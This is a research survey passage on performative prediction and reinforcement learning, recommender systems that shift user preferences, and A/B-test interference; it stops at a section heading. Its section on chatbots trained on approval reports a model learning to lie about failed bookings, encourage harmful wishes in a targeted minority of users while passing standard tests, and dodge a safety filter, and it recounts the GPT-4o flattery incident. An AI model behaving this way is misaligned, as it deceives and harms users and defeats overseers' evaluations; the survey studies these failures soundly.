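The paper's smallest example has one state and two actions. If the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-e\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+e\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and gives a reward of $\tfrac12$ at every step. Choosing $a$ a quarter of the time raises the average reward to $\tfrac12+e/8$, because occasionally choosing $a$ increases the reward for $b$. But in the environment this better policy creates, $b$ has a higher reward than $a$, so a retrained learner stops choosing $a$ and the average reward falls back to $\tfrac12$.

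To find conditions for convergence, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the discounted number of times it visits state $s$ and takes action $a$. The total reward is then the sum of $d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is a straight line in $d$, so retraining faces the same problem as with the straight-line loss above. They cure it by regularisation, which here means subtracting a penalty that adds curvature:

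$$\max_{d}\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. If rewards and transitions respond to $d$ with sensitivities of at most $e_r$ and $e_p$, and there are $S$ states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem whenever

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2e_r+5S\,e_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

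This condition is hard to meet. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, transitions that do not respond at all and rewards with a sensitivity of 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 76,000, even though rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to no more than 10. The penalty would far outweigh the reward, and the policy would do little except spread its visits evenly. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 multiplies the required $\lambda$ by 10,000. A longer effective horizon therefore makes this guarantee harder to obtain, although it also brings more delayed effects into the optimisation, as the previous section described.

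Regularisation can stop the delivery app's cycling, but it also moves the stable point. At $e=1.5$, an extra penalty of $\theta^2/2$ makes the app settle at 0.29, whereas the original problem's stable point is 0.40. The new point happens to be nearer the app's optimum of 0.25, but where promotion creates a habit, a penalty moves the app away from its optimum.

In simulation, retraining converged with much weaker regularisation than the theorem requires. Mandal and colleagues used a grid world, a standard toy environment in which an actor crosses a board of squares and is penalised for entering bad ones. One agent chose the direction of each move and retrained repeatedly. Other agents, each with a slightly different picture of the board, could overrule it by accepting a penalty. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly, but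 not when they switched abruptly to whichever action looked best. With smooth responses and varying $\lambda$, it converged only when $\lambda$ was large enough. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary, and a deployer can learn little from it about how much regularisation a particular system needs.

A learner that works from samples sees the changed environment only through the policy it has deployed, so Mandal and colleagues must assume that this policy already visits the situations needed to learn the next one. A deployed system that no longer shows some kinds of item may not meet this assumption.

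### Slow worlds, large worlds and optimal policies

The basic theory assumes that the environment responds at once to the current policy and is unaffected by anything earlier. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as the current policy. It assumes that both effects are weak enough for the environment to settle if the policy stays the same. It then compares retraining every round, waiting several rounds between updates, and a new method that also waits but combines data from all the rounds since the last update, drawing more from the recent ones.

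They tested the methods in a grid world where the second agent moved 50% or 15% of the way to its new response each round. Over 20 trials, the combined method settled fastest in both cases. They measured settling by the distance to the average of each run's last ten solutions, so the result shows how soon a method stops changing but not how good its final policy is.

Waiting longer between updates can stop retraining from converging. Suppose the delivery app's customers move halfway to their new response each round, with $e=1.5$. The app converges if it retrains every round, because the customers' gradual adjustment damps the swings, but it goes back to cycling between 0 and 1 if it waits for them to adjust fully before each update. Rank and colleagues avoid this through regularisation and their limits on sensitivity.

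Most deployed systems have far too many states to list. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) describes each state-action pair by a fixed set of known features and assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in them. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, though it can grow with the fifth power of the number of features, so twice as many features may need 32 times as many samples. Applied to the earlier setting with a list of states, the result reduces the required regularisation by a factor of order $S^{3/2}/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 30,000 for the ten-state example. These results are proved mathematically, on the conditions that the features distinguish between different patterns of visits and that the response of the transitions stays below a fixed limit,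 which no amount of regularisation can raise.

These methods are all designed to find stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first algorithm proven to reach an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, lets the environment respond, measures the total reward, and then does the same in the opposite direction. It averages many such comparisons to estimate which way to adjust the policy. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every policy visit every state often enough, and that the regularisation outweigh the environment's response.

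Chen and Huang's test environment has five states and four actions, and an action's reward equals the probability with which the policy chooses it. If the starting policy chooses all four actions equally often, each has a reward of 0.25. With rewards fixed at that level, no other policy would do better, so retraining leaves the policy unchanged. A policy that always chose the same action in a given state would earn 1 per step. Chen and Huang's algorithm moved away from the starting policy and reached clearly higher values, with and without the regularisation term.

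But it evaluated about 800,000 policies, each in the environment that policy would produce. A computer can do this when the environment's response is a known formula. For a real service, each evaluation would mean releasing a slightly different policy and waiting for the world to adjust. At one release a day, this would take about 2,200 years. The number of evaluations also grows with about the fourth power of the precision required. A firm that wants the optimal policy would probably need a good model of how its users respond, and the difficulty would then be making that model accurate.

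### When the world is another learner

Sometimes the part of the world that responds is an optimising system. Mandal and Radanović analyse a game in which a leader deploys a policy and a follower adapts to it. The follower chooses better actions more often, and a parameter sets how strongly it favours the best one. Their bound on the leader's sensitivity grows with that parameter, so the guarantees weaken as the follower becomes a better optimiser. Perdomo and colleagues point out that in games of this kind the performatively optimal solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and foresees the reply.

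Pricing is one example, because one seller's price changes the demand that another seller's algorithm learns from. Suppose that two hotels on the same street have no cost per room, and that each sells $12-2p+q$ rooms a night, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ its rival's, both in tens of euros. A hotel that takes its rival's price as given earns the most by charging $p=3+q/4$. If both hotels keep retraining this way, each settles at a price of 40 euros and earns 320 euros a night.

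If one hotel foresees the other's reply, it raises its price to about 43 euros, the other raises its own to about 41, and the first earns slightly more than before. The two hotels would earn the most together if both charged 60 euros, which would bring each of them 360 euros a night. Simple retraining cannot keep prices there, because a hotel whose rival charges 60 earns the most that night, 405 euros, by dropping its price to 45.

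Policies that observe past prices can remove this temptation. Suppose that each hotel charges 60 euros as long as the other does, and 40 for ever after if the other undercuts it. Undercutting gains 45 euros once and loses 40 on every later night, which is unprofitable if

$$45<40\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

or in other words if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.53. At a discount factor of 0 the threat has no force. So the long horizon and richer observations that would help a designer account for delayed effects can also sustain high prices at the guests' expense. The calculation shows only that such policies would pay. It cannot tell us whether learning algorithms find them without instruction, or how often they do so in real markets.

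With several learners, there may be no single optimal policy, because the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Chen and Huang report that Sahitaj and colleagues extended the framework to several competing learners in 2025, and that this work also aims at a stable outcome.

### Whom the theory leaves out

Performative prediction and performative reinforcement learning cover only effects that change the data or rewards the system later receives. A system can therefore reach its performative optimum while a harm that changes neither, such as the neighbours' lost sleep, continues.

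The calculation also largely leaves out the interests of people who do respond. A hotel guest who books elsewhere reduces profit and so appears in the calculation, but one who stays and pays 20 euros more appears only as revenue. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction makes smoothness assumptions about how people adapt, whereas related models represent what people want. The theory can therefore cover habits and mistakes as well as calculated responses, but we cannot tell from $D(\theta)$ alone whether a response left anyone better off.

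*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) also points out that Perdomo and colleagues consider only worlds in which some model is in use, so their definitions cannot express the effect of deploying a model compared with having none. The bank's model could be stable, and every default it forecast could come true, even if far fewer people would have defaulted without it.

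A deployer or a regulator can account for third parties by adding the harm they suffer to the objective, and the same mathematics then applies. Suppose that the delivery app has to pay 0.3 per unit of promotion, equal to the harm to the neighbours, and that customers tire at $e=0.5$. An app that anticipates its customers' response would then choose 0.35, the best amount overall. An app that only retrains would settle at 0.47, and the charge would have to rise to 0.475 to bring it down to 0.35. The right charge therefore depends on how the firm updates its system as well as on the harm. The simulations in this literature assume a response and then study the learner, so they do not show how large either factor is in practice.

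## Incentives to change the user in recommenders and chatbots

A recommender that shows people political videos may change their politics. If they watch more after this change, and the training process links the extra viewing to the videos that led to it, training rewards the system for changing viewers, and the system can learn to choose videos that do so. Without that link, the change is a side effect of its recommendations.

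Viewers may end up with the same opinions whether the recommender had an incentive to change them or changed them as a by-product, so their opinions alone do not show which happened. A better test is to ask whether the same training would produce the same policy if videos had no effect on opinions. If it would, the change in the real world is a by-product. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a shorter planning horizon can remove an incentive but does not change by-products.

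### Drift without foresight

De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate the by-product with a platform that recommends political news. A user's opinion $x_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and each article has a stance $r_t$ on the same scale. Reading an article moves the opinion part of the way towards the article's stance:

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)x_t+\alpha r_t$$

The recommender shows an article with stance 1 to anyone whose opinion is above 0.5, and an article with stance 0 to everyone else. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a user who starts at 0.55 moves to 0.64 after one article and to about 0.95 after ten, while a user who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.05 after ten, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to about 0.9. The rule depends only on the user's current opinion and would be the same if articles had no effect on opinions, so the polarisation is a by-product.

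The drift in this model comes from rounding each user to the nearer extreme. If the recommender could show the user at 0.55 an article at 0.55, her position would not change. The model therefore suits platforms where the most one-sided items rank highest.

The simplest remedy that De Pasquale and colleagues consider is to show, with probability $\varepsilon$, an article whose stance is random. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the upper user sees an average stance of $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$, so her opinion ends up fluctuating around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. The lower user's opinion settles around 0.1, so the gap between them is still eight times its initial size. Random articles matter more early on, when a single one with a stance below 0.3 is enough to move the upper user from 0.55 to below 0.5.

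The remedy lowers engagement, which in the model is proportional to the product $x_t r_t$. In the long run the upper user's average engagement falls from 1 to $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. (The product is a sensible measure only for the upper group, because a user at 0 who reads an article at 0 agrees with it completely but counts as not engaged.) In simulations with 100 users over 30 steps, De Pasquale and colleagues found that both polarisation and engagement fell as $\varepsilon$ rose. They expect a better trade-off from ranking methods that find articles that offer a new viewpoint but otherwise match the user's interests.

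Without the remedy, the upper user's engagement rises from 0.55 to 0.95 over the first ten articles because she has become easier to serve, not because the recommender has improved. If a training process can trace this gain to the articles that produced it, it has an incentive to favour them.

### When training rewards the change

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. They do not regard it as inherently bad, since a good collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions. It becomes a problem when a system meant to predict clicks improves its score by making people more predictable.

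Such an incentive can exist without affecting what a learner does. Krueger and colleagues call it *hidden* if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. They built two tiny problems, called unit tests, to find out which learning algorithms leave the incentive hidden.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but it removes all of the first number's variance at the next step, which makes that number trivial to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes this bad prediction to get easier data.

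The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. This is like showing an article that gets fewer clicks today but makes the reader easier to please tomorrow. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a step, and one that always defects averages −½. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect, so it fails the test if it cooperates.

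Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Many failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth at regular intervals. Each learner still optimised only for the short term, but the copying favoured those whose earlier behaviour had made their present data easy. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between copying.

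Failures occurred even when the copying took place at every step, so selection over a longer period does not fully explain them. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to start from the better state and score well. The same correlation caused failures in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, even without a population. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

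A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee that a system will behave short-sightedly. Bandits cannot plan a long manipulation, but this is less reassuring if the process for choosing among them may favour one. Suppose a company runs twenty versions of a short-sighted recommender and each month copies the versions with the highest watch time. It may end up keeping those that happen to make users easier to please, although none of them plans ahead and nobody at the company intended it.

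Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, a competing learner gets the benefit. In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary algorithms. The exception was some cases with few learners and very short intervals, where cooperation still reached 20%.

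Context swapping did not work well in the larger simulation, a news recommender. There, seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users visit less if the top article doesn't match their interests. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra shift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not find the incentive. Context swapping also assumes that the copies do not interfere with each other, which is unlikely on a social platform.

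### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses causal diagrams to locate the incentive. A recommendation can affect the reward through the user's recorded behaviour, as the designer intends, or by changing the user's unrecorded opinions, which then affect later clicks and the reward. User tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its reward in the second way. A policy *exploits* user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected opinions, which is the test described at the start of this section.

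More detailed logs do not easily remove the hidden path. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article on federal politics.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, which is a much simplified version of an effect that some studies of social media have found. No click probability can rise above 75%.

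Suppose showing this user eight right-wing articles would raise their chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the maximum. Showing 30 left-wing articles at the original click rate would get 12 clicks on average, while showing eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones would get about 17. Over only ten recommendations, eight right-wing articles followed by two left-wing ones would get 2.3 clicks instead of 4, so a system with such a short horizon would have no incentive to start with the right-wing articles.

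Q-learning found a plan of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their leanings, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It did not use this plan on centrists, because it could not polarise them. It treated users not seen in training the same way.

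A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can do well without exploiting tampering, yet their algorithm learned to tamper each time they retrained it. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because about a third of the random recommendations also come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident. Still, it suggests that a company may not be able to tell from reward figures alone which kind of policy it has.

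### Predicting and penalising the shift

A company could try to detect a harmful policy before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using a model of users trained on past recommendation lists and the choices people made from them. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. An assumed formula turns these preferences into the probability that she will choose each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities match what people chose.

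The model can then simulate how users would respond to a recommender that has not been deployed. It estimates a user's preferences, simulates the user's choice from the new recommender's list, and adds that choice to the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how the recommender would shift preferences across the whole population.

Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts" as preference changes that they are willing to trust, and treat large departures from them as suspicious. Their reference points are the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations, which serve as a rough substitute for having no recommender. A policy scores well if the items the user chooses would also have appealed to her under both sets of preferences.

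They tested the idea on simulated users who choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences and are therefore easier to engage. A reinforcement learning recommender drove users towards one such set of preferences, and a short-sighted recommender did so more weakly. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were under each set of preferences. The penalised recommenders learned to maximise all three columns, weighted equally.

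| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the reinforcement learning recommender's engagement by about 30%. The higher sum is less informative because the penalised system was trained to maximise it, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked.

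These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on the learned user model instead, the penalised one reached a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17 but still ranked the two correctly. A company could have used it to choose between them, but not to judge how badly the unpenalised one would perform.

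*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) raises a different worry, because in its model maximising engagement takes almost no skill. The model represents a user's preferences and each item as vectors of length 1. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. Consuming an item turns the user's vector towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it.

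A recommender can succeed with any item a user likes even slightly if it keeps recommending that item, because her affinity for it grows with repetition. With a response strength of 0.1, an initial affinity of 0.2 rises to 0.96 after 30 repetitions. The system doesn't need to plan or model the user. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total loss, compared with perfect recommendations, stays below a fixed limit however long this continues. They also describe a "mode collapse", in which people with somewhat different tastes all converge on the nearest available item.

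They then reward the system for keeping preferences where they started. Repeatedly recommending the item closest to those preferences fails because it still pulls the user towards that item, but a suitable random mixture can keep her preferences roughly stable. For a listener who likes jazz and folk equally, randomly alternating between jazz albums with some folk and folk albums with some jazz can keep her tastes balanced. If the catalogue contains only pure jazz and pure folk, the method isn't guaranteed to work. It also requires people to become less responsive over time and the system to be able to infer their initial preferences.

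These models use random recommendations for different purposes. De Pasquale and colleagues add them as noise that weakens the pull of the extremes, Carroll and colleagues use them to estimate how users would naturally change, and Dean and Morgenstern choose the mix of recommendations to cancel out the change in users.

### From simulated users to real ones

All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulated users, and in every case the researchers built into their models how content affects preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they also chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users. The simulations show what learning algorithms do when they can increase their reward by changing people, but not whether they can do so on a real platform.

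For the results to carry over, (1) recommendations would have to change people's preferences by a useful amount, (2) the changed preferences would have to raise the reward soon enough to count, and (3) the learning algorithm would have to detect the connection among the other reasons people watch more or less. Experiments on live platforms can measure how much recommendations change people. The other two conditions depend on how the system is specified and trained, which outsiders rarely see.

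Many recommenders in use probably have horizons too short to meet the timing condition. The live-streaming recommender on Kwai is more likely to meet it because its horizon is much longer. Its higher revenue may have come from finding authors whom viewers already liked, or from strengthening viewers' attachment to them.

A company could investigate this by training a second version of the system that never serves the same viewers for long, as in context swapping, and so gains little from changing them. If this version made much the same recommendations, an incentive to change viewers probably would not explain them. A difference would be harder to interpret, because switching viewers also leaves the system with less information about their tastes, which it could legitimately use.

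### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbots raise a similar problem when their developers train them on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, a second language model supplied their ratings, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings they tested.

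| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience soon after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
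| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Only the advice setting directly rewards changing the user, because a user who takes the action rates later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the chatbot exploits a wish the user already has, and the conversation ends after one reply, so whatever happens to her afterwards lies beyond the planning horizon. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether a longer horizon makes the behaviour worse.

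In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, but the chatbot still learned to give it to them. It recognised these users from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible, and treated nearly everyone else properly. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with such a user. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

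A chatbot has less opportunity for this with paid raters, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate it. It can learn weaknesses that raters share but cannot adapt to each rater. Features that remember a user or otherwise adapt to her supply the information needed to target her.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of it, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, which the filter was worse at recognising.

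The study had no human participants, and its simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made language models better at misleading the people who evaluated their answers. The stakes in that experiment were lower, but the evaluators were looking for errors, while someone who asks a chatbot for comfort may not be.

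In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after users complained of flattery. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have caused the problem. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said these changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

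Before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". But people in a small trial rated it well, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that these ratings persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The trial had the same weakness as the training because both relied on users' immediate approval, which a model that flatters people can be expected to win.

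OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, but if they come to depend on it, a longer horizon could reward that dependence, just as an app that anticipates its customers' habits has a reason to promote more.

OpenAI's account is evidence that a reward based on approval can contribute to flattery in a widely used product, although the company changed several things at once. To measure whether flattery also changes the people who receive it, researchers would need a separate experiment that randomly assigns people to a flattering or a neutral chatbot and later tests something other than approval. For example, they could ask participants to assess their own business plans and compare their assessments with those of independent judges.

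### Judging a changed preference

Even a precise measurement of how people have changed would not establish that the change was bad for them. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the items chosen under the unpenalised reinforcement learning recommender were worth 7.49 by users' final preferences and −0.08 by their initial ones. Whether the system served them well therefore depends on which preferences are used to judge it.

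Judging a system by the user's old preferences treats all learning as harm, even when someone who disliked opera has come to love it. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a related point about a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord, because a system that keeps following her old tastes will serve her badly. Dean and Morgenstern's objective has this drawback, since it gives the highest reward for no change. Carroll and colleagues also do not want a system that keeps preferences static, which is one reason they combine several measures.

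If we judge a change in users by the preferences they have afterwards, any thorough enough change will seem acceptable. If a recommender turned a casual player into a devoted gambler, the gambler would give it the highest rating. Surveys of long-term satisfaction have the same weakness if the product has changed what satisfies people.

The preferences a person would develop with random recommendations depend on what is in the catalogue, so they are not a neutral standard. If most of the available videos are designed to make people angry, a random selection will make them angry. Carroll and colleagues offer safe shifts only as a cautious list of preference changes to trust, and accept that using it will flag some harmless policies.

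Krueger and colleagues prefer to look at how the change came about. They would remove the system's incentive to alter preferences without giving it an incentive to preserve them, so that people could still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. This avoids ranking one set of preferences above another. But it doesn't protect against changes that are by-products. In the opinion model, a rule with no incentive at all can push people to the extremes.

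Some outcomes harm users whether or not their preferences have changed. A traveller whose chatbot invented a booking wanted a ticket before the conversation and still wants one at the airport. A relapse into drug use damages a person's health whether or not she approves of it at the time. Lost money and false beliefs about checkable facts are also harms of this kind, and companies can measure them without deciding which preferences should count.

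Changes in taste and political opinion are harder to judge. A reader who moves from 0.55 to 0.95 may have learned something or may only have seen the same view repeated, and the number is the same either way. One could ask whether she would accept the change if she knew how it had happened. If she found out that an app had shown her opposing articles because they would make her more partisan, she might well object but keep her new opinion. Thorough enough manipulation could also change her answer. Asking people in advance avoids this problem for changes they can foresee, such as learning to enjoy classical music or taking up gambling, but most people who open a news app have not thought about which opinions they would be willing to give up.

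## What field experiments on recommenders have measured

Platforms constantly run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version of a recommender or a new one and compare how the two groups behave. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the version. This is the best way to find out how recommendations change people on a live platform. But companies design most of these tests to decide quickly whether to launch a change, and such tests miss a good deal of exogenous feedback.

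### What an ordinary A/B test misses

A week-long test cannot detect a habit that takes three months to form. The treatment and control groups also watch videos by the same creators, and one model usually learns from both groups' data, so the new version can change what the control group sees, which is called interference.

A simple formula shows how much interference can matter. Suppose that a user's daily watch time in minutes is

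$$b+d\,x+g\,\rho$$

where $x$ is 1 for a user who has the new version and 0 for anyone else, and $\rho$ is the share of all users who have it. The number $d$ is the direct effect on the user, and $g$ is the effect that reaches everyone through shared data or shared content. A test compares users with $x=1$ and $x=0$ at the same $\rho$, so it measures $d$, however many people take part. A full launch moves both $x$ and $\rho$ from 0 to 1, and its effect is $d+g$.

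Suppose a new recommender shows more unfamiliar videos. This reduces each user's watch time by one minute, but the data it collects improve everyone's recommendations, which adds three minutes. The test would show a loss of one minute, although a launch would produce a gain of two. In the earlier example of sensational videos, $d$ is 1 and $g$ is −10, so the company would see a gain in the test and a loss after the launch. The gap between the test result and the launch result is the bias named in the title of *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), which relates it to performative prediction.

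Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, study the part of this gap that comes from training data. They call it symbiosis bias because each algorithm's performance depends partly on data that its competitor generated. They found it in a large A/B test on a global recommender. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives an example. If the new algorithm favours long videos, the pooled data contain more of them. This changes the model's estimates of how many people finish a video, and therefore its recommendations, for both groups.

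The obvious remedy is to train each algorithm only on data from its own group, but this leaves each with less to learn from, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) reports that companies often cannot separate the groups. Brennan and Lin also simulated a design that assigns clusters of users together and one that divides the catalogue as well as the users. Every design reduced the bias to some extent but brought new problems. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* proposes keeping the pooled data and weighting each data point in training according to the estimated probability that it came from either group. None of these methods corrects for effects that appear after the test ends.

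### How Google measured ad blindness

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google's search advertising group measured slow changes in users. The group wanted to know whether people who see many ads, or poor ones, learn to ignore them, an effect they called ads blindness. Tracking the gap between groups in a months-long A/B test can miss this effect, because the direct effect of showing different ads also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can hide a slow change in users.

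Their solution was to show both groups the same ads for a period after the test. This removes the direct effect, so any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they saw during the test.

With this method alone, the researchers would learn nothing until the test ended, often after about three months. To follow the change as it happened, they ran a second experiment alongside the first, in which a new random set of users got the test ads each day. Each day's users saw the same ads as the long-term group that day, but had seen the ordinary ads on nearly all earlier days. The difference in how often the two groups clicked measures how much the long-term group has changed.

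Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, which one can write as

$$\Delta(t)=\Delta_\infty\left(1-e^{-t/T}\right)$$

where $\Delta_\infty$ is the eventual change and $T$ sets the pace. Suppose that $T$ is 60 days, and that extra ads raise revenue by 5% at once but eventually reduce clicking by 8%. After two weeks only about a fifth of the decline has happened, and revenue is still up by about 3%. In the long run it is about 3% lower than before the change.

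In 2011 Google used its results to change the function that ranks ads in its auctions, so that it accounted for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also used them to cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Google had measured an effect outside its specification and then added it to the specification. It had a strong reason to do so, because ad blindness reduces the clicks the system receives.

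Google identified users by cookies, which people can delete, so the long-lived cookies in the study may not represent all users. Hohnhold and colleagues think this bias is unlikely to explain their results, because ad quality predicted how users changed, and it is hard to see why it would predict a bias caused by cookies. They also point out that an experiment on users cannot capture how advertisers and publishers react.

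Some platforms keep a group of users out of all new features for much longer, to measure the combined effect of many launches. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used such a group at Facebook as a nine-year experiment on advertising. This kind of holdout can measure long-term effects, but it is still subject to interference because its members read posts by people outside the group.

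### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers, in a friendly tone, that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

The platform ranks videos by a score. During a campaign from 29 April to 6 May, it added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The bonus stopped for each user once a sleep clip had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. Over the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment users and 2.3% of the control users had at least one sleep clip in their feeds.

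People in the treatment group used the app 2.18% more than the control group overall, and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. For a typical user, who spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. In the paper's week-by-week estimates, the effect outlasted the campaign.

| Difference from control group | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
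|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.82% | +6.93% | +4.95% | +3.60% |
| Total use | +2.07% | +0.86% | +0.94% | No clear difference |

The late-night result is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the campaign week, the effect is about 15 times its standard error, even when each user counts as a single observation. The later effects on total use are much less certain, and in some weeks they only just pass a lenient statistical test.

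Most people in the treatment group never saw a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than the average across the group. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a clip raised late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average. The increase was probably smaller relative to viewers' own usual late-night use, because only people who open the app at night can see a clip, and they presumably already used it at night more than average.

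The campaign may have worked as intended on some people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this difference is only marginally significant.

### Whether the recommender had learned something

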